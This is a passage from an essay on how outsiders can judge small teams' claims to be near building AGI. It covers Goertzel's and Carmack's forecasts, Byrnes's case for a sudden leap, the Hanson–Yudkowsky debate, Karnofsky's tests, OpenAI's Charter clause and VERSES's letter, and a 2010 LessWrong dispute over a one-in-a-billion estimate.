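By 2024 Goertzel had dropped the condition. Al-Sibai reports in *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts* that Goertzel, speaking in Panama that year, said human-level AGI would most likely come in 2029 or 2030, with some chance of 2027. He called it "quite plausible" that it could arrive in three to eight years. Later that year he told TechRadar that "we're going to get to human-level AGI" in three to five years, and that one or two years was not impossible.

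Of these two similar statements, only the second could turn out to be wrong, because something can be quite plausible and still not happen. If there is no human-level AGI by the end of 2029, Goertzel's prediction of "three to five years" will have failed, regardless of funding.

Between 2006 and 2024, his predicted date for AGI moved from 2016 to about 2029 or 2030, a slip of roughly nine months per year. The comparison is a little unfair, because the earlier date was conditional, but a donor who heard "ten years" in 2006 would still have wanted to know that in 2024 he would predict about five more.

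Goertzel's later estimates also aren't about his own project, OpenCog Hyperon, and neither article gives a date for it. Hyperon is an attempt to build an AGI that knows who it is and pursues goals in the world. He favours combining neural networks with logical reasoning and a kind of simulated evolution. If OpenAI or Google builds an AGI in 2029 that everyone accepts as one, Goertzel will have been right about the date, but this won't support the claim that a small team could have built it.

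### Whose 60% it was

John Carmack's prediction is the one most often repeated, usually in words he didn't use. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, from early 2023, he said that a few years earlier he had estimated a 50-50 chance of AGI showing "clear signs of life in 2030". He had since raised this to "maybe a 60% chance", and he put the chance by 2050 at 95%. The phrase "initial success" comes from the magazine's introduction, not from Carmack.

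"We" in that sentence means the world. Carmack told his own investors only that there was a "non-negligible chance" he would work out some of the important parts, not that he was likely to make the breakthrough. He said of the $20 million bet on his research: "It might pan out, it probably won't." He thought it would be "incredibly hubristic" to say he was confident of beating OpenAI, DeepMind and the Chinese laboratories. He gave himself "a couple percent chance" of success, which he considered a good bet for someone who could afford to lose the money.

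So Carmack never gave Keen a 60% chance of building AGI by the end of 2030, although this is a natural way to read the headlines and has served as an example of stated odds in the sections above. His two figures are very far apart. Suppose that "a couple percent" means 2%, and generously assume that all of it falls before the end of 2030. Then, if someone does show signs of life by that date, the chance that it is Keen is at most

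0.02 / 0.60 ≈ 0.033, or about one in thirty.

The calculation is rough, because Carmack gave no date for the 2%, and building AGI may be harder than showing signs of life. But it shows that little of his optimism about 2030 was about his own company. He said Keen would probably fail, so its failure by the end of 2030 would match his prediction.

### Signs of life and prototypes

Carmack set a high standard for signs of life. He meant a being running on computers that "most people recognize as intelligent and conscious", at roughly a human level, even if it had not had much effect on the economy. Later in the interview he described an important milestone as something like a toddler, a conscious creature that can learn and be taught but "can't even do multiplication".

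A system could easily meet one of these descriptions without meeting the others. A toddler is conscious and can learn, but it can't do most of what adults do. The AI systems of 2026 can multiply and prove theorems, but that doesn't settle whether most people regard them as conscious. To judge the prediction, someone would have to decide which description to use and then, presumably, ask the public. If Huang is right that OpenAI has already reached AGI, Carmack may even have been too cautious about the date. In that case, AGI would have come from a company that once tried to recruit him, through a kind of model he had decided not to work on.

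Later descriptions of the goal changed it again. In *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii), where Sutton is chief scientific adviser, announced that the two men were "deeply focused on developing a genuine AI prototype by 2030", and on documenting signs of life. This was a target, like Yudkowsky's 2010, since people can be deeply focused on something and not achieve it. Sutton also called 2030 a target, for a "prototype AI to show signs of life", according to TechSpot's *John Carmack foresees a breakthrough in artificial general intelligence by 2030*. That headline, however, presents the target as something Carmack foresees.

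Carmack came closest to a small-team claim with his belief that the program for AGI would be a few tens of thousands of lines long, so that one person could write it. Part of his evidence was that a person's DNA comes to less than a gigabyte, and he put the part that describes the brain at about 40 megabytes. He also thought that about half a dozen insights were still missing. But the first AGI could have as little code as he expected and still cost billions of dollars to train. As Carmack pointed out, the core code of GPT-3, an early large language model from a well-funded laboratory, was only thousands of lines long.

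### What Keen has done so far

Keen could less easily blame a failure on a lack of money than Goertzel's projects could. According to The Decoder, Carmack could have paid for the work himself, but he thought risking other people's money would make him more disciplined. He told Dallas Innovates that he wanted to find the missing insights before buying large amounts of computing power, rather than spend the $20 million in two years and then raise hundreds of millions more.

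By May 2025 the company had six researchers, including Carmack and Sutton. In his notes for a talk in Edmonton, Keen Technologies' *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), Carmack acknowledged wasted effort. He had started by writing code at too low a level, had put off larger experiments for too long, and had spent time on Sega games before deciding that Atari games were more useful because so much research had been done on them. In 2023 he had hoped that a system could learn about the world by watching television as well as by playing games. By 2025 he had put television aside because the games still had enough unsolved problems.

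Carmack's team had built a robot that plays a real Atari console. A camera films the screen, a learning program on a laptop chooses the moves, and motors move the joystick. In most Atari research, the simulated game pauses while the program computes its next move, but a real console keeps running. He found that many of the best modern methods performed very poorly when their actions took effect after a short delay. To his surprise, the hardest part of the project was getting the machine to read the score reliably.

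Carmack also listed what such programs still couldn't do. Researchers commonly report results after 200 million frames, more than a month of continuous play, while a graduate student can learn a game in about an hour. A program that learned one game and then spent a long time on others would play almost at random when it returned to the first, though it relearned the game faster than before. Carmack called this forgetting "unacceptable". He hoped for a digital toddler by 2030, but thought that no system could yet do some of the basic things that cats and dogs do.

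In June 2026, Keen published a fuller account of the robot, *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a version that anyone can build for less than $1,000 and that ran for weeks without breaking down. Not counting computing time, it responds to visual input in about 165 milliseconds, which is close to a person's reaction time. The robot learned six games from scratch, four or five times each. The runs took about 145 hours in total, or five to six hours each, and nobody had to intervene. The researchers also found that even small differences between the conditions in which a program learned and those in which it was later used could make it play significantly worse, and they concluded that robots need to keep learning while they work.

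This research is useful and supports Keen's view that an intelligent machine should learn continually from its own experience. But Javed and colleagues were testing whether existing learning methods would work on a physical machine, and they didn't claim to have found one of the half-dozen missing insights. Nothing in the talk or the paper is a sign of life in Carmack's sense, and neither he nor his colleagues suggested that it was.

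The paper was on the programme of an August 2026 conference in Montreal. By then Sutton and Javed had left to start Oak Lab, so Keen had lost both its best-known researcher and the designer of its robot. If Oak Lab produces a prototype with signs of life before the end of 2030, Sutton will have met the target he and Carmack announced in 2023, but Keen will not have.

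## Whether anything can count as evidence before the system exists

In four years Keen has built a robot that plays Atari games and has shown nothing that looks like AGI. That is a bad sign only if a team on its way to AGI would have had more to show by now. Some people expect the key idea to come late and the results to follow almost at once, in which case a team a year away from AGI could look much like one making no progress.

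### Byrnes's case for expecting little warning

Steven Byrnes defends this view in detail in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). "Foom" is AI researchers' slang for a sudden, local leap in an AI's abilities. Byrnes works on AI safety and has no such project to promote. He thinks the leap would probably be a disaster, and he hopes the people working towards it keep failing until someone has a much better plan for making it safe.

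Byrnes claims that there is a far better way to build AI, which nobody has found yet. He calls it a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and thinks large language models lack it. His evidence is the human brain. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has about 100 million similar units, and Byrnes believes they all run more or less the same learning method. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which is small. Yet humans learned to farm, do science and build rockets with this one design and no upgrades, so a method that can do all this exists. Byrnes argues that nobody knows what it is, because anyone who did could write a program that did the same things.

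He also guesses that the method could train a human-level AI from scratch on a single gaming graphics card, using a thousandth of the computing used to train a leading language model in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. One commenter put the price of 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations at roughly $200,000. At that rate, Byrnes's AI would cost about $13,000 to train. He thinks tens of thousands of people and groups could use the method once it was known.

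Byrnes's claim about the size of the team covers only the last stage of research, which begins when the new method first does something impressive that language models can't, and ends with superintelligence. He doesn't think a few people could start from nothing and quickly find the method, since researchers have already spent decades looking. He thinks the last stage would take between zero and 30 person-years of research, so ten people could finish it in three years or less. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, allows millions of person-years for the same stage.

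Byrnes expects the last stage to be short mainly because he thinks the core of intelligence is simple. He also argues that a brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself instead of copying people. Language models look useful early because they imitate human writing, but he thinks this makes it hard for them to go far beyond what people already know. He compares a brain-like AI to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned go and chess by playing against itself. It takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but only a little more to get it far past that level. Byrnes can't think of anything that would stop a brain-like AI short of superintelligence once it could do impressive work.

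If he is right, outsiders would see very little in advance. He puts the time between "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligence at two years at most, and it could be close to zero if a single training run were enough. The developers wouldn't need revenue to pay for computing, and they would have more useful things to do than release a product. Just before it succeeded, the method might look like probabilistic programming does today, a branch of AI that beats a few benchmarks and has some enthusiastic supporters but is ignored by most people.

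### The replies

One objection is that if such a powerful method existed, someone would already have found it. Byrnes's main answer is that the cortex proves there is something left to find. He accepts that very profitable breakthroughs seldom go unnoticed for years, but he gives examples of things that people could have invented much earlier, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. A problem can also be very hard and still have a short solution, and he mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when he wrote despite a million-dollar prize.

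The cortex does prove that, but it doesn't prove that the method is simple, that it would run on a gaming graphics card or that the last stage would be short. The reply is also stronger against a particular company than against Byrnes. His argument requires only that somebody eventually finds the method, which he guesses will take 5 to 25 years. Someone who backs a named team has to explain why its few people will soon find what everyone else has missed for decades.

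Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote one of the most detailed replies. He argued that a less efficient version of the method would come first, and that someone with a large data centre would use it to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card. Developers could also combine the new method with language models, which would make the change more gradual. And a simple idea can take a long time to develop. Greenblatt thought a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but getting them to work as well as they do took years of research.

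He also doubted that AlphaZero was a good precedent. Programs took many years to pass through the human range at chess and go. He estimated that even AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times as much computing to get from a skilled player's level to far above the best human's.

Another commenter argued that because evolution works in small steps, each of which has to be useful, the brain probably contains many separate improvements. If there are 20, researchers who had found a few of them might have a mediocre AGI and a lot of work left to do. Someone else replied that researchers needn't find the parts in the order in which they evolved. If you copy a steam engine piece by piece, your copy may do nothing until you add the last piece.

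Byrnes agreed that the method would work badly before it worked well, but he thought nobody would be impressed at that stage because language models would still be better. He also doubted that imitation would help, because a person who automatically repeated whatever she heard would probably learn less. He compared today's language models to the go programs that came before AlphaGo, which played quite well until a different approach overtook them. Greenblatt pointed out that if this comparison holds, language models would do much of people's work first, and their successor would then use vast computing resources, which is very different from a few people in a basement.

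Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 chips would go from unimpressive results to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group had built powerful AI. A team that used 100 chips or took three months would fall outside this estimate, so we can infer little from it about his view of small teams in general.

One reader complained that Byrnes had justified his most controversial claims only by intuition. This seems fair for his claim about computing power, which he said he wouldn't defend in the essay. He did argue for his claim about person-years, mainly on the grounds that intelligence has a simple core, but a simple core could still take many years to develop.

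### What would contradict this view

Some observations would contradict Byrnes. He thinks language models will never become superintelligent, and in June 2025 he expected everyone to find out "quite soon". He would also be wrong if a brain-like AI spent many years as a useful but mediocre assistant, or if hundreds of person-years of work failed to turn an impressive version into a superintelligent one.

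It is less clear what a language model would have to do to refute Byrnes. He gave the example of founding a company and building it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. A commenter called this an absurd standard for AGI, since hardly any people could meet it. Byrnes replied that he meant it only as an example of something AI obviously couldn't do yet, not as a definition. OpenAI's announcement of September 2026 is unlikely to persuade him by itself, because he had already predicted that "AGI" would decay into a marketing term.

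Greenblatt thought the enormous investment in AI was already modest evidence against a sudden leap to AGI, favouring the gradual view by about two to one. People who expect AI to improve gradually can predict such investment before AGI arrives, while people who expect a leap out of nowhere had no particular reason to predict it. By that ratio, someone who had been 90% sure of a sudden leap should now be about 82% sure.

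These tests apply to the general theory, and none helps an outsider judge a particular team. If Byrnes is right, a team two years from success may have nothing impressive to show, and neither will most of the teams that are going to fail. Poor results are therefore little reason to give up on a team and no reason to believe in it. A donor who accepts Byrnes's theory still has no way to choose among the thousands of groups that could afford to try.

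### Engelbart and the record of similar teams

Robin Hanson took the opposite approach in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, asking how similar teams had done in the past. He imagined a company called UberTool, which plans to develop tools that help improve one another and to keep them private until it is far enough ahead to take over the world. He then described a real team that had come close to trying this.

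Hanson asked what odds of taking over the world it would have been reasonable to give Douglas Engelbart's team at the Stanford Research Institute. In 1962 Engelbart, an engineer, proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including how to build better computer tools. His team invented the mouse and built a working hypertext system. In 1968 he showed both, along with video conferencing, to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco, in what people now call "the mother of all demos". Engelbart never said that his team might take over the world, but he had seen earlier than almost anyone what computers would be used for, and he had led a skilled team towards it for years.

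Engelbart's case is a problem for anyone who hopes to judge a small team by its early results, because few teams have had better ones. He was right about the technology, and it changed the world, but it spread to other laboratories and companies, which developed it further and made most of the money. Hanson thought this was normal. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, quotes him as saying that most tools need "thousands of small insights" from a large community as well as a few big ones.

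Yudkowsky objected that Engelbart's tools helped people write, organise and share their ideas, but left the thinking to the same human brains, and a mouse doesn't make a brain much better at inventing the next tool. An AI that could rewrite its own program would be improving the program that makes the improvements, so each gain could make the next one easier.

That important difference makes Engelbart's example weaker evidence about self-improving AI. But in 2008 nobody had built an AI of the kind Yudkowsky meant. If only such projects are similar enough to count, there is no record to look at, and an outsider has to decide whether to trust Yudkowsky's theory. Byrnes can't use the same objection, because he thinks the leap would happen even without self-improvement. He would have to say that Engelbart's idea wasn't powerful enough.

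Even if people agreed on which teams were similar, they would need a lot of them. Suppose that ten teams as promising as Engelbart's had all failed. If each had really had a 10% chance, and their results were independent, the chance that all ten would fail is

0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.35, or about 35%.

Ten failures would be quite compatible with a 10% chance for the next team. But if every team had a 10% chance, the probability of 30 failures in a row would be about 4%, so after 30 failures 10% would start to look too high. Hanson's one very good example should make people suspicious of a team that claims a 90% chance, but it hardly helps them decide between 10% and 1%.

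### How the two men's other predictions turned out

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what would happen in AI before anyone built a superintelligence. In 2023 the blogger 1a3orn went through the 700 pages of the debate and its sequels, looking for predictions that people could already check. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, he scored each one by asking who would have been more surprised by what happened, someone who had believed Hanson or someone who had believed Yudkowsky. He thought five of the disputes were fairly easy to decide.

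| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI come before computer copies of human brains? | Probably | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky, by a little |
| Will AI systems be able to share what they have learned easily? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI project help other projects much? | No | Yes | Hanson |
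| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |

1a3orn concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, though he could see a case for anything from a draw to a clear win for Hanson.

The last three questions matter most for small teams. A small team will struggle to stay ahead if its rivals can easily copy its improvements, or if progress requires more chips than it can afford. The computing used to train leading systems doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and 1a3orn thought this growth had nearly always been essential to their progress. Even Keen, which he considered frugal, needed equipment that would have been the world's most powerful supercomputer in 2008. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had guessed that an ordinary desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a person's.

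There were only five questions, though, and one person chose and marked them. Several readers disagreed with the marks. One pointed out that companies usually train each new language model from scratch, which doesn't look like easy sharing, and would have given that point to Yudkowsky. Another thought Yudkowsky had clearly won on how soon AI would arrive and how general it would be, and Hanson on the importance of computing power, huge investment and large projects.

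1a3orn did not pick a winner between the two men on whether AI would need the knowledge that people had built up over centuries. Yudkowsky thought a good enough design could do without most of it. In 2017 the program AlphaGo Zero became better at go than any human without studying human games, and he took this as strong support. But GPT-4, a much more general system, learned from an enormous amount of human writing. Yudkowsky has also said that during the debate he expected simple designs to work across many subjects, but 1a3orn searched the text and couldn't find a clear statement of this prediction.

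Byrnes could accept all these marks and keep his theory, because they cover the years in which language models took over and he thinks the next method will be quite different. But Yudkowsky also drew conclusions from the human brain about how much computing AI would need, and those conclusions did badly. Byrnes's figure of one gaming graphics card comes from similar reasoning, so people should be slower to trust it.

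### What Karnofsky wanted to see

Holden Karnofsky (2011) looked for evidence in the past achievements of the Singularity Institute's staff. Interviewing them for GiveWell, he said he saw little in their record that he would call impressive, meaning "accomplishing something that many have tried to do but few have succeeded at". He mentioned patents, publications and commercial products. He didn't think the Institute needed any of these to carry out its mission, but he argued that if its staff had rare insight, they should be able to turn some of it into a success that outsiders would recognise. Trying to do so would also make them answer to something other than their own intuitions.

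Karnofsky's examples were programs for speech recognition and translation, which he considered harmless. The staff were not convinced, because they wanted safe AI to come before unsafe AI and worried that publishing anything of general use for building AGI would help the wrong people. They also said they had often changed direction. Yudkowsky, for example, had started to create a programming language called Flare, which might have impressed people, but had decided it was the wrong problem to work on. Karnofsky said he understood, but as an outsider he would wait for the achievements.

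Karnofsky put the same suggestion to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a donor to the Institute. In their published conversation (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn compared the Institute's work to the search for a cure for a fatal disease, and argued that nobody would insist that the cure also be useful for something else. Tallinn, who had spent most of his life programming, also vouched for the staff's intelligence and their grasp of the problem.

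A year later, Karnofsky still thought the Institute lacked both achievements and impressive endorsements. Its supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. But he had found no public statement by either man agreeing with the Institute's specific views, and he suspected from watching them speak that they disagreed with it. He also thought the Institute had passed up chances to test itself. Its published goals were either very basic, such as designing a new website, or very vague, such as publishing more papers.

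In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) mostly accepted the point about endorsements and said that, as far as he knew, the Institute hadn't tried very hard to get them, though the leading AI textbook now discussed the work of people associated with it. He rejected commercial products because he thought they would take too much time away from the main work. He agreed that the Institute should test itself wherever it could, but said this was hard for people forecasting the distant future, who might wait 30 years to find out whether they were right.

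The Institute's worry about publishing was reasonable and may have been sincere. But a team that had discovered nothing could express the same worry, so an outsider learns very little from it. Karnofsky's suggestion largely avoided this problem, because a team can sell a translation program without explaining how it works.

He also chose his examples well. The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, came out of research on translation at Google in 2017, so a team on the path AI actually took might well have produced a good translation program. If Byrnes is right about the next path, the same test would work badly, because the new method wouldn't do anything better than existing products until the very end.

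Karnofsky's test is better for raising doubts about a team than for showing that it will succeed. Carmack had done several things that many people had tried and few had managed, yet he gave himself only a couple of percent chance of success. Better evidence would be a step toward AGI itself that better-funded rivals had tried and failed to achieve. The team should also say in advance what it will attempt, because otherwise it could try ten things and announce only the one that worked.

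### OpenAI's promise and VERSES's letter

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made a promise that depended on judging an AGI project before it had succeeded. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*).

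The clause's probability and time limit make it more precise than most statements about AGI, but it didn't specify who would estimate the probability or from what evidence. If OpenAI made the estimate, it would be judging both a rival's chances and whether that rival cared enough about safety. Two honest experts could disagree about whether a project's chances were 40% or 60%. Byrnes's theory makes the problem worse, because he allows at most two years between a method that seems irrelevant and a superintelligence. A project might therefore meet OpenAI's condition before it had anything to show.

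On 19 December 2023, VERSES AI, a small company from Vancouver, appealed to the clause in a full-page New York Times advertisement addressed to OpenAI's board. *Claiming 'significant breakthrough,' AI company seeks support from OpenAI* (Wright, 2023) reports that the company said it had made a "significant internal breakthrough" that could lead to more advanced AI. In a press release the same day, VERSES (2023) said its approach was active inference, a method pioneered by its chief scientist, the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Active inference is based on the theory that brains constantly predict what they will sense, and learn and act to make those predictions more accurate.

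VERSES's *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI* begins with a remark that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made in Cambridge seven weeks earlier. Altman had said that AGI would need another breakthrough, because he didn't think teaching a model to copy human behaviour and writing would be enough. Even if he was right, his remark was no evidence that VERSES had made that breakthrough. In *The Science and Standards Behind the Breakthrough*, VERSES says it believes it has found a "more promising path" to AGI. A path can be more promising than its rivals and still be very unlikely to lead to AGI within two years.

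In *VERSES Declares Path to AGI, Now What?*, a discussion of the letter on OpenAI's public forum, one person pointed out that the clause invited any company that thought it had a path to AGI to announce it. Someone replied that a company close to AGI wouldn't need to pay for an advertisement, because it could demonstrate its product. VERSES was also publicly traded, so it had a reason to advertise a breakthrough whether or not OpenAI offered to help.

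OpenAI kept competing. VERSES had not built AGI when the two years ended in December 2025. This doesn't prove that VERSES fell short of the condition in 2023, because a single failure can't show that the odds of success were low. The Charter didn't require OpenAI to disclose its estimate of VERSES's chances.

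## What stated odds add, and what they cannot settle

OpenAI didn't have to publish an estimate of VERSES's chances, so nobody outside the company could dispute one. People who state their odds in public give others a specific claim to dispute. In August 2010, LessWrong readers argued at length over one such number, the chance that Yudkowsky would succeed in his plan to build a Friendly AI.

### One in a billion

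multifoliaterose, the critic who objected to Yudkowsky's large claims for his own work, was then a graduate student in pure mathematics. In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), he quoted Yudkowsky on what would happen if a meteorite hit him. Yudkowsky had said that he knew of nobody at present who could take over the project. On 19 August multifoliaterose followed this with *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), in which he argued that nobody could have good reason to think himself the most important person in history unless he had already, and very visibly, changed the fate of humanity.

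The number came up in the comments. A reader called Unknowns listed three beliefs that nobody could reasonably hold together with much confidence:

- I am critical to a Friendly AI project that has a significant chance of success.
- There is no significant chance of Friendly AI without this project.
- Without Friendly AI, the world is doomed.

Unknowns thought it unreasonable to put the chance that all three claims were true above 5%, though a person might go as high as 70% without being crazy. Yudkowsky replied that he certainly didn't go as high as 70%. multifoliaterose then said he objected mainly to the claim that Yudkowsky was critical to a promising project. He put the chance of Yudkowsky "playing a critical role" in a successful Friendly AI project below one in a billion. He added that it might be much lower, but he would need time to work out how much.

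Yudkowsky replied that he wished the rules of argument let him declare that his critic, multifoliaterose, had just blown himself up. He asked what multifoliaterose knew about Friendly AI that he didn't. Another reader found it ironic that someone who had just criticised Yudkowsky for overconfidence was so sure of himself.

When multifoliaterose asked why his estimate looked overconfident, a commenter offered a rough calculation with three factors:

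- a 10% chance that AGI is easy enough for the world to build in the next few decades
- a 1% chance that, if so, a team of "supergeniuses" can build the Friendly kind first
- a 10% chance that Yudkowsky manages to put such a team together

Multiplied together, these give

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or one in ten thousand.

The commenter thought these figures were conservative. People could quibble with them, but it was hard to see how that could account for a factor of 100,000.

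Someone else joked that if multifoliaterose knew what one in a billion meant, he was offering Yudkowsky a bet at a billion to one, and Yudkowsky should take it. A follow-up suggested that Yudkowsky pay one cent if he made no useful contribution in the next 50 years and receive $10 million if he did. Those stakes match the odds, but a useful contribution is much easier to make than a critical one, so multifoliaterose could consistently have refused the bet.

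Odds of one in ten thousand and one in a billion are very different to a donor, though both mean "almost certainly not" to most people. If a Friendly AI were worth a trillion dollars, the first chance of getting it would be worth $100 million and the second would be worth $1,000.

### What the number was a probability of

One reader pointed out that, taken literally, the probability was already 1, because Yudkowsky was the main researcher on his own project. The reader suggested splitting the estimate into the chance that anyone ever creates Friendly AI, the chance that the Institute contributes if someone does, and the chance that Yudkowsky contributes if the Institute does. The reader then asked which of the three was most responsible for the estimate being as low as one in a billion.

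That was the right question, because people could arrive at a tiny probability for different reasons. Someone who thinks Friendly AI is impossible is not objecting to Yudkowsky in particular, whereas someone who thinks it is likely but expects Google to build it is making a claim about small teams.

multifoliaterose explained a little later that his low number came from his impression that the Institute meant to build an AGI by itself. He thought there was only a small chance that "any group of the size of SIAI" would develop AGI in the next 50 years. He also thought that anyone attempting it should first have worked on ordinary AI programs, to get a sense of how hard even mundane tasks are, and as far as he knew Yudkowsky hadn't. Vladimir Nesov, a regular on the site who worked on the same problem, told him that the plan was to build an AGI eventually and that the present work was theory.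 multifoliaterose admitted that he hadn't considered this.

In October he published *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure*, a list of eight mistakes in his argument. One concerned the estimate, a startling conclusion he had announced before giving his reasons and without saying precisely what it covered. He had meant Yudkowsky's attempt to build, "in collaboration with a group of a dozen or fewer people", a Friendly AI that would then improve itself very rapidly. He hadn't meant to include Yudkowsky's advocacy, which might be doing a lot of good.

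This version specifies how many people are on the small team, and it is much less likely to come true than the original. A person can play a critical role in Friendly AI by writing something that a thousand engineers at a large company later use. So some of the disagreement in August may have come from people putting odds on different events.

A reader asked him for a new probability to go with the new wording. He declined for now, saying that people are bad at putting numbers on small and unstable probabilities and that he wanted to set out his reasoning first. One critic took this to mean that he couldn't estimate even to the nearest factor of ten. Others defended him, arguing that people who name a figure too early tend to stick to it.

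In February 2014 he added notes to both of the August posts. He wrote that *Existential Risk and Public Relations* had rested on a "somewhat unrepresentative picture" of the Institute, and that his concerns had been legitimate but less important than he had thought. He wrote that *The Importance of Self-Doubt* had negative connotations he hadn't intended, and that he would have framed it differently. He thought neither post's criticisms applied to MIRI in 2014. The notes don't mention the one-in-a-billion figure, which he had given only in a comment, so he didn't withdraw it there.

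### How doubt about an argument limits a small probability

The commenter with the three factors had a further argument, which would work even if the three factors were probably wrong. Suppose multifoliaterose was 90% sure of the reasoning behind his one in a billion, and thought there was a 10% chance that something like the one in ten thousand was right. His overall probability should then have been

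0.9 × 10<sup>-9</sup> + 0.1 × 10<sup>-4</sup> ≈ 10<sup>-5</sup>, or about one in 100,000.

This is 10,000 times his stated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the rival estimate, which he thinks is probably wrong. To keep his total close to one in a billion, he would have to give that estimate at most about a one in 100,000 chance of being right, and few people can be that sure of an argument about the future of technology.

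Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg give the general formula in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about risks that experts consider extremely unlikely. If X is the event and A means that the argument about it is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Most experts report only P(X | A), the probability of the event if the argument is sound. The main example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared would destroy the Earth. Suppose that physicists calculate the risk at one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake. The reader then needs to know how dangerous the machine would be if this calculation were one of the mistaken ones, and can't work that out from the physicists' figure.

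One defender of multifoliaterose asked why anyone was shocked by odds of one in a billion, since success might require three independent events, each with a chance of one in a thousand, or nine, each with a chance of one in ten. The reply was that a forecaster who gives such odds has to be practically certain that success requires so many unlikely events, not just find it plausible. If there is a modest chance that success requires only a few, that possibility will account for most of the overall probability.

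Another commenter suspected that multifoliaterose was taking the wrong kind of average. People torn between one in a billion and one in ten thousand tend to pick something in between by counting zeros. With 90% weight on the first estimate and 10% on the second, that method (a geometric average) gives about three in a billion, but the laws of probability require the arithmetic average, which gives one in 100,000. multifoliaterose replied that he had meant the arithmetic average and still got one in a billion. If so, he must have given almost no weight to any estimate like the commenter's.

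### Whether this makes every wild claim respectable

multifoliaterose wasn't persuaded by the calculation. He felt that similar remarks "could be used to justify nearly anything", and this is a serious objection. An advocate can always invent an optimistic model, ask the sceptic to give it just a 10% chance of being right, and let it dominate the sum.

If a man says he will build AGI in his garage by next Tuesday, my reasons for dismissing him could be faulty. But a fault in my reasons is no evidence that he can do it, and his chances might be only slightly better than I thought. If they are one in a billion when my argument is right and one in a hundred million when it is wrong, a 10% doubt about my argument raises the total only to about two in a billion. The formula raises his chances substantially only if somebody has a reason to put P(X | not A) much higher.

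So the dispute in 2010 was about whether one in ten thousand was a reasonable estimate for someone who set multifoliaterose's arguments aside. People can at least discuss each of the estimate's three factors. multifoliaterose had reasons for lowering them. He said that in pure mathematics the best researchers are many orders of magnitude more productive than others, and he doubted that the Institute's researchers were near the top of the range. But to reach his own estimate while leaving the other two factors at 10%, he would have had to cut the team's chance of building Friendly AI first from 1% to one in ten million. His reasons don't seem nearly strong enough for that.

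Another reader challenged the estimate by calculating how many rivals Yudkowsky would need. The reader supposed that there was only a 1% chance of AGI in the not-too-distant future, and that ten people, chosen at random from equally qualified candidates, would play critical roles in making it Friendly. For Yudkowsky's odds to be as low as one in a billion, there would then have to be 100 million candidates. By this reader's figure, about 3.3 million people worked in all computing and mathematical occupations, and hardly any of them had heard of Friendly AI. multifoliaterose answered that candidates aren't equally qualified, and that the reader had assumed somebody would make AI Friendly before somebody else built the unfriendly kind.

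Unknowns argued for a general rule that one in a billion is always too low for a claim that a significant number of people believe, unless somebody has actually calculated it. To show how small that number is, it described a perfectly reliable machine that prints only 1s if a certain religion is true, and otherwise prints 0s and 1s at random. A person who starts at one in a billion should think the religion about as likely as not after 30 consecutive 1s. Unknowns reported a willingness to convert by then, and expressed doubt that people who claimed to need 66 really would.

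Other readers rejected the rule. One objected that people can't make a hypothesis more likely just by thinking of it. Another pointed out that two claims can each be above the minimum while the chance that both are true falls far below it. A generous minimum also can't apply to every claim in a group when only one of them can be true. If 500 teams each say they will be the first to build AGI, their chances can't add up to more than 100%, so the average team has at most a 0.2% chance, however much anyone doubts the arguments against it.

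I think the commenter with the three factors is mostly right. Their calculation makes odds of one in a billion very hard to defend, though it does little to support their own estimate of one in ten thousand, which they called crude.

### What one result can tell an onlooker

When people disagree about a team's chances, how much they learn from the result depends on the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the result is under one view than under the other.

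Carmack's 60% was for the whole world, so this example uses an imaginary team. A believer gives the team a 60% chance of building AGI by the end of 2030, and a doubter gives it 1%. If the team fails, the doubter had given that result a 99% chance and the believer 40%, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1 in the doubter's favour. If it succeeds, the ratio is 60 to 1 in the believer's favour.

| The two views | If the team fails | If the team succeeds |
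|---|---|---|
| 60% against 1% | 2.5 to 1 for the doubter | 60 to 1 for the believer |
| One in ten thousand against one in a billion | 1.0001 to 1 for the doubter | 100,000 to 1 for the believer |

An observer who initially thought the believer and the doubter equally likely to be right should be about 71% confident in the doubter after a failure, and 98% confident in the believer after a success. An observer who initially favoured the believer by ten to one should still favour the believer by about four to one after a failure.

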